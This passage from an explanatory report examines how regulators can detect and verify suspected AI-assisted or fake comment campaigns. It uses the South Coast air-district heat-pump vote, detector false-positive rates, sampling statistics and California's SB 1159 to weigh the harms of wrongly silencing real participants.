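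On a real platform, the people who interact with a campaign can outnumber its members. *Coordinated Activity Modulates the Behavior and Emotions of Organic Users* (2024) studied tweets about the Gaza conflict and identified 1,034 coordinated accounts, along with 1,766 organic users who had reposted or replied to them. An investigator who flagged both groups as coordinated would be right about only 37 percent of the accounts. Some of the organic users may have replied to disagree.

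Other people can be flagged merely because a campaign amplifies their posts. In August 2026 X reported that it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that about 200 of them posted against AI data centres and amplified posts by real US citizens. If accounts like these reposted a resident worried about a local data centre, the resident could suddenly gain dozens of links to fake accounts without having done anything to create them.

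An investigator can reduce this kind of error by counting only the actions an account takes itself and ignoring what others do to it. The order of events also helps, because someone who had complained about data centres for a year before the bots appeared probably did not get the idea from them. *TeleTwin* recommends looking at account history, changes in network position and the direction of influence. These checks are less useful for a new account, or for someone who read the campaign's posts without reacting and later repeated the claim. In public records, that person may look just like a late recruit.

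### The cost of each error

Days before the 30th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre in June 2019, Twitter suspended hundreds of accounts that had criticised the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Twitter accidentally blocked accounts of China dissidents ahead of Tiananmen anniversary*. The owners included dissident writers and an activist who had helped document the disappearance of Uighurs, according to Inquirer's *Twitter apologizes for suspending accounts critical of China*. CNN (2019) reported that a routine sweep for spam and other inauthentic behaviour had caught the accounts. Twitter apologised after an outcry and promised to overturn any errors, according to Reuters' *Twitter apologises for blocked China accounts ahead of Tiananmen anniversary* (2019).

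The scale of such sweeps makes mistakes inevitable. Twitter said it challenged 8 to 10 million accounts a week over suspected manipulation, according to B&T's *Twitter Slammed For Removing Anti-China Accounts On Eve Of Tiananmen Square Anniversary*. If 99.9 percent of those challenges had been justified, 8,000 to 10,000 a week would still have been wrong. The dissidents had supporters who noticed, including a US senator. Most wrongly suspended users have to rely on an appeal, which comes too late if it succeeds only after the anniversary has passed or the consultation has closed.

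Removing suspected comments can distort a consultation more than the campaign does. Suppose the 9,900 organic commenters on a rule are evenly split, and all 100 campaign comments oppose it. The campaign raises opposition from 50 to 50.5 percent. Suppose officials then delete every comment that a detector flags. The detector catches 80 campaign comments but also wrongly flags 30 percent of real opponents and 2 percent of supporters, the false positive rates that *TeleTwin* found for two communities in its quiet test. The deletion removes 1,485 real opponents and 99 supporters, and measured opposition falls to 42 percent. Such uneven errors are plausible because people who share the campaign's view are the most likely to sound like it.

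Whether to remove an account depends on how bad each error would be. If *C*ₛ is the cost of silencing a real participant and *C*ₘ the cost of leaving a campaign account in place, removal is worthwhile only when the probability that the account belongs to the campaign is greater than

*C*ₛ / (*C*ₛ + *C*ₘ)

If silencing a real person and missing a campaign account are equally bad, removing a flagged account makes sense only when the probability that it is a campaign account exceeds 50 percent. The detector with 45 percent precision falls just short of that for a typical flagged account. If silencing a person is nine times as bad, the probability must exceed 90 percent. At a false-positive rate of 16.6 percent, the detector flags about 20 real people for each campaign account, so removing every flagged account would make sense only if missing one campaign account were more than 20 times as bad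 as silencing one person.

A false positive does less harm when a software maintainer uses a flag only as a reason to inspect the code again. If the endorsements were honest, the extra inspection wastes a few hours or days, but trusting false endorsements and accepting malware could harm everyone who installs the program. A detector whose flags are wrong nine times out of ten can still be worth using for this purpose, but it would be a poor basis for banning contributors or publicly calling them fake.

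## How a decision-maker can check a suspected campaign

If a detector's flag is only a reason to look again, the obvious next step for a regulator is to ask the people named on the letters whether they sent them. An air-quality agency in Southern California tried this after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing one of its proposals, but got five replies.

### The South Coast air-quality case

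The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules meant to move buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules aimed to raise heat pumps to 90 percent of heater sales by 2036. They would have added a fee of $50 to $500 to each gas appliance but would not have banned gas. The agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

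Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times traced the 20,000 emails to CiviClick, which sells "AI-powered" software for advocacy campaigns, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company.

Some of the emails looked odd to the agency's staff. One thanked the agency's head, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his staff had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about theirs. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion from so few replies.

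Klink says the campaign produced "real emails from real voters". He and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described it in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick approached more than half a million people in two rounds, because the agency amended the rules halfway through. The second round brought in three times as many emails as the first. If the total was 20,000, the first round produced about 5,000 emails and the second about 15,000. The same people may have written in both rounds, so even if every email was genuine, there may have been as few as 15,000 senders. The company denies sending any email without consent, according to *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a Fast Company article reposted by Qoshe.

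Nobody outside the company has established whether AI wrote any of the emails. Clevinger boasted in the interview of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" instead of form letters, which would fit AI drafting. He later told reporters that CiviClick offers such tools but did not use them in this campaign. He also said the company "generated" 20,000 messages, but that could mean only that it persuaded people to write them.

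Later accounts left out this uncertainty. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, the bill's author refers to at least 20,000 comments "generated by AI". A coalition of local governments adds that "many" people disowned their letters when the agency checked, although the agency had found three who did.

It is also unclear who paid. Klink did not answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, which owns the local gas utility. The utility publicly opposed the rules. But Klink also runs his own firm, and nothing published shows that Sempra paid.

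Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink and Clevinger also say that their campaign made the difference, but they sell such campaigns. Board members had other reasons to hesitate. Klink says almost 40 local governments were among the opponents, and a federal prosecutor had warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The vote would have tied 6–6 if one member had changed sides.

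By mid-March 2026 no authority had opened a formal investigation, and none appears to have announced one since. Twenty-two state and local officials have asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. The request was in a letter sent by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules.

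### What five replies can establish

If three of five people who reply deny sending their letters, the denial rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 percent. If only 15 percent of all the supposed senders would deny their letters, five random replies would still include three or more denials about one time in 40. If 95 percent would, three or fewer denials would be about equally rare.

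Even that range assumes the five people who replied were typical of the other 167. If everyone who stayed silent had sent a letter, denials would make up 3 of 172, or 1.7 percent. If none had, the figure would be 170 of 172, or 99 percent.

The bias could go either way. If people whose names were misused were three times as likely to reply as real senders, perhaps out of anger, the five replies would imply a true share of about 33 percent. But if some letters carried invented or disused addresses, real senders would be easier to reach, and if they were three times as likely to reply, the same replies would imply a true share of about 82 percent.

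A Sierra Club campaigner also reached four people on the list, and all four denied writing. With a sample that small, the share of people on the list who would deny writing could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent, and a campaigner for the losing side is not a neutral interviewer. Together, the denials are good evidence that some letters were false, but they don't establish whether there were a few hundred false letters or most of the 20,000.

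A larger random sample would make the range much narrower. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the share of false letters, assuming everyone in the sample replies truthfully.

| Replies | Nobody denies | 10% deny | 60% deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 52% | – | 15 to 95% |
| 100 | 0 to 4% | 5 to 18% | 50 to 70% |
| 300 | 0 to 1% | 7 to 14% | 54 to 66% |

A hundred replies would be enough to tell a campaign with a few bad entries from one that is mostly fake. Three hundred would give a usable estimate of the fake share, and that estimate would be almost as accurate for 2 million letters as for 20,000.

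A bigger sample does not correct for non-response, however. If 240 of 300 people reply and 144 of them deny sending their letters, the true share of denials among all 300 could be anywhere from 48 to 68 percent, even before allowing for sampling error. At the South Coast response rate, an agency would have to email about 3,400 people to get 100 replies, and 97 percent would still not have answered. It would learn more by choosing 100 people at random and pursuing each of them by post and telephone.

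The agency should also find the contact details itself, for example from the voter register, rather than use those given in the letter. If an organiser invented both the name and the email address, an AI agent can answer the agency's email and confirm the letter. The agency should contact people quickly, because someone who pressed a button on a campaign page may have forgotten it six months later.

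### Stolen names, hidden organisers and AI drafting

An interviewer should ask the person named on a letter whether they agreed to a letter, whether they saw the final version, and whether they hold the opinion in it. The answers help to separate three situations that news reports about fake comments often mix together. Asking only "Did you send this letter?" is too crude, because someone who took part willingly might not recognise the finished text. CiviClick, for example, says that its software asks people how a proposal would affect them and uses AI to turn their answers into an email.

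| Situation | Evidence that would establish it | What to do with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Stolen identity:** someone used a name without consent | A denial from the real person, and no record that they agreed | Remove the name, but still check any factual claim |
| **Undisclosed organisation:** real people agreed to write, but the campaign hid who was behind it | Contracts, payments and the platform's records | Count the people if their opinion matters, and treat repeated text as one argument |
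| **AI drafting:** a person used AI to express a view they hold | The person's own account, or saved drafts | Treat it like any other letter |

Using someone's name without permission wrongs both that person and the regulator. Hiding the organiser misleads the regulator about where the letters came from, even though the signatures are genuine. Drafting letters with AI is not wrong by itself, and it helps people who find writing difficult.

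California's SB 1159, signed on 30 September 2026, makes a similar distinction. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a person has contacted a government agency, but people may use AI for their own comments. The ban applies only when AI is used, so if Clevinger's denial is true, it would not have covered any stolen names in the South Coast emails. The law also lets agencies use an official tool to check for AI content, but the committee's analysis describes that tool as covering audio, images and video, so it would be little help with an emailed letter.

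Another new law applies whether or not AI is involved. California already prohibited lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support. The Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026) describes a bill that extends the ban to the organisations that employ them. It also forbids them to use a person's name without permission in messages to state officials. The bill became law on 13 July, according to the committee's list. It may not cover a case like South Coast, because the air district is a regional body.

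### What other records can prove

A decision-maker can sometimes expose a stolen name by replying to the message. Takemura recounts that two county commissioners in North Carolina answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, which were part of a campaign that also involved CiviClick. The people they wrote to had not sent the emails and did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

Identity checks at the point of submission are easier to run on thousands of letters, but they prove less. *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, an article in Planning Magazine by two specialists in public engagement, suggests asking for a ZIP code. This would stop a careless outsider but not an organiser whose mailing list already contains ZIP codes. A verification code sent to a phone is harder to get around, but it shows only that someone controls the phone, and one organiser can control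 many. Checking official identity documents would establish that the person exists, but not that they wrote or even read the letter.

The platform's records can provide better evidence of consent. For each letter, an investigator would want to see when the person opened the campaign page, which device they used, what they typed and what they agreed to. Without these records, the shared address in the South Coast emails is weak evidence, since a platform may send every customer's letter from one address. But if the records show 500 people consenting from a single device within ten minutes, the investigator would have reason to doubt that those people consented. An agency can ask the company for its records, and a prosecutor may be able to compel the company to produce them.

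Payments can show who is behind a campaign, but seldom what they knew about it. In a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area, Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a business group, the Bay Area Council, paid a software company that sent at least 85 letters about a rule on gas water heaters. At least ten people said that letters in the wider campaign had used their names without consent. Lobbying disclosures show that the oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 between April and June 2026, while the Council was campaigning against the rule.

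The disclosures connect Chevron with the organiser but not with the disputed letters. Chevron is a member of the Council, which did not answer questions about what the money was for. The ten disputed letters also date from 2025, before the payment.

An agency could avoid some of this investigation by requiring anyone who organises comments in bulk to state, when submitting them, who is paying, what text they supplied and how many people they approached. In the South Coast case, the board would have learned that at most about 4 percent of the people approached had responded. The other 96 percent may not have disagreed, but a board member who knew the response rate would be less likely to mistake the emails for a spontaneous public outcry. Dishonest organisers would ignore the requirement, but it is easier to prove that they had a contract and left the disclosure form empty than to prove that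 they intended to deceive.

### Deciding without counting heads

Checking senders matters less if the number of senders has little influence on the decision. An agency can reduce the letters to a list of distinct claims, record the evidence for each and investigate each one once. Some opponents in Southern California described the rules as a mandate to give up gas, which was wrong however many people wrote it. Others said that some homes would need expensive electrical work, which could be right even if the letter carried a stolen name. Staff could check that claim against installers' prices, much as a software maintainer can inspect the code itself.

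South Coast AQMD's *Comment letters* shows how much depends on whether a board counts letters or lists claims. Its grouped entries total more than 850 letters against the rules and about two dozen in favour. But it also names heater manufacturers, cities, chambers of commerce, environmental groups and the American Lung Association, whose letters are on both sides. Their arguments would be easy to miss in a count of letters but would appear in a list of claims. Board members could then ask whether they would vote the same way if each argument had reached them only once.

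Lawyers disagree about whether headcounts should matter. *Fraudulent malattributed comments in agency rulemaking*, a law review article, argues that people are wrong to treat the process as a vote, and that fake comments therefore do little harm. Brookings' *Democratizing and technocratizing the notice and comment process* finds the law less clear. When Congress set up the federal procedure, it left open whether agencies should consider public opinion or only look for relevant information. The law review article's view is hard to apply to the South Coast board, where insiders believed the volume of emails had swayed members.

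Weighing arguments is also vulnerable to AI agents, which can produce 200 different objections as easily as 200 copies of one, and staff need time to check each new objection. An agency can limit the damage by giving priority to claims that come with evidence. It can also use AI to sort the comments. *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments*, published on Schneier on Security, suggests that AI could pick out what is distinctive in each comment. Staff would still have to check that the software had not dropped an unusual but important point.

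Officials who want to know what the public thinks should survey a random sample of residents. A sample of 1,000, with a good response rate, would estimate support for a rule to within about 3 percentage points. Because officials choose whom to ask, an organiser can't gain weight in the survey by sending more letters. Even if 20,000 real people had joined the South Coast campaign, they would be 0.12 percent of the district's residents, and a sample of 1,000 would include about one of them.

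Many residents will never have thought about water heaters, so their survey answers may depend on how the question describes the cost. A smaller random panel that hears evidence from both sides would give more considered answers, but a sample of 100 people can measure public opinion only to within about 10 percentage points. A persuader could also target the members of such a small panel, which is a good reason to keep their names private until they finish.

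Postponing the decision in response to suspicious letters can give the organiser what it wants, even though it seems safe. In the Bay Area, the Council claimed victory when staff recommended delaying the water-heater rule by a year.

### Privacy, anonymity and access

Californians can currently speak at local public meetings under an alias or without giving a name or address, and an identity requirement would end that anonymity. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, told the state Assembly that officials could hardly tell which comments came from humans without violating the commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition, which defends free speech and access to public records, feared that an agency might declare a critic to be an AI and leave the critic's comment out of the record.

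The coalition's concern about ordinary AI use is also reasonable. SB 1159 protects AI-assisted comments only if their volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". A journalist who uses an AI agent to send the same records request to every city in California might exceed that limit without deceiving anybody.

Extra checks can reduce access even when nobody abuses the rules. Online comments let carers, shift workers and people with disabilities take part in decisions that once required an evening at a public meeting. Some of them will drop out at each extra step, and some will worry that the agency might leak their details. Governments are tightening checks anyway. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require human verification of every electronic comment, according to O'Reilly. In August 2026 New Mexico's environment department changed its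 comment portal after reports of fraudulent submissions supporting a data centre (KSFR, *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports*, 2026).

One compromise is to verify people privately and publish their comments without names. This protects them from employers and neighbours, but not from a leak or from the agency itself. Checking a random sample of comments after they arrive intrudes on far fewer people and requires nothing extra from anyone when they write. An agency that investigates 300 of 20,000 comments leaves 98.5 percent of the senders alone.

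A call from a regulator can feel like an accusation, particularly to someone who has just criticised it, so the interviewer should explain that the regulator chose the person at random. The sample should include letters from both sides, because a regulator that checks only its opponents' letters will miss fake ones that support it. The net-neutrality consultation had millions of fake comments on each side.
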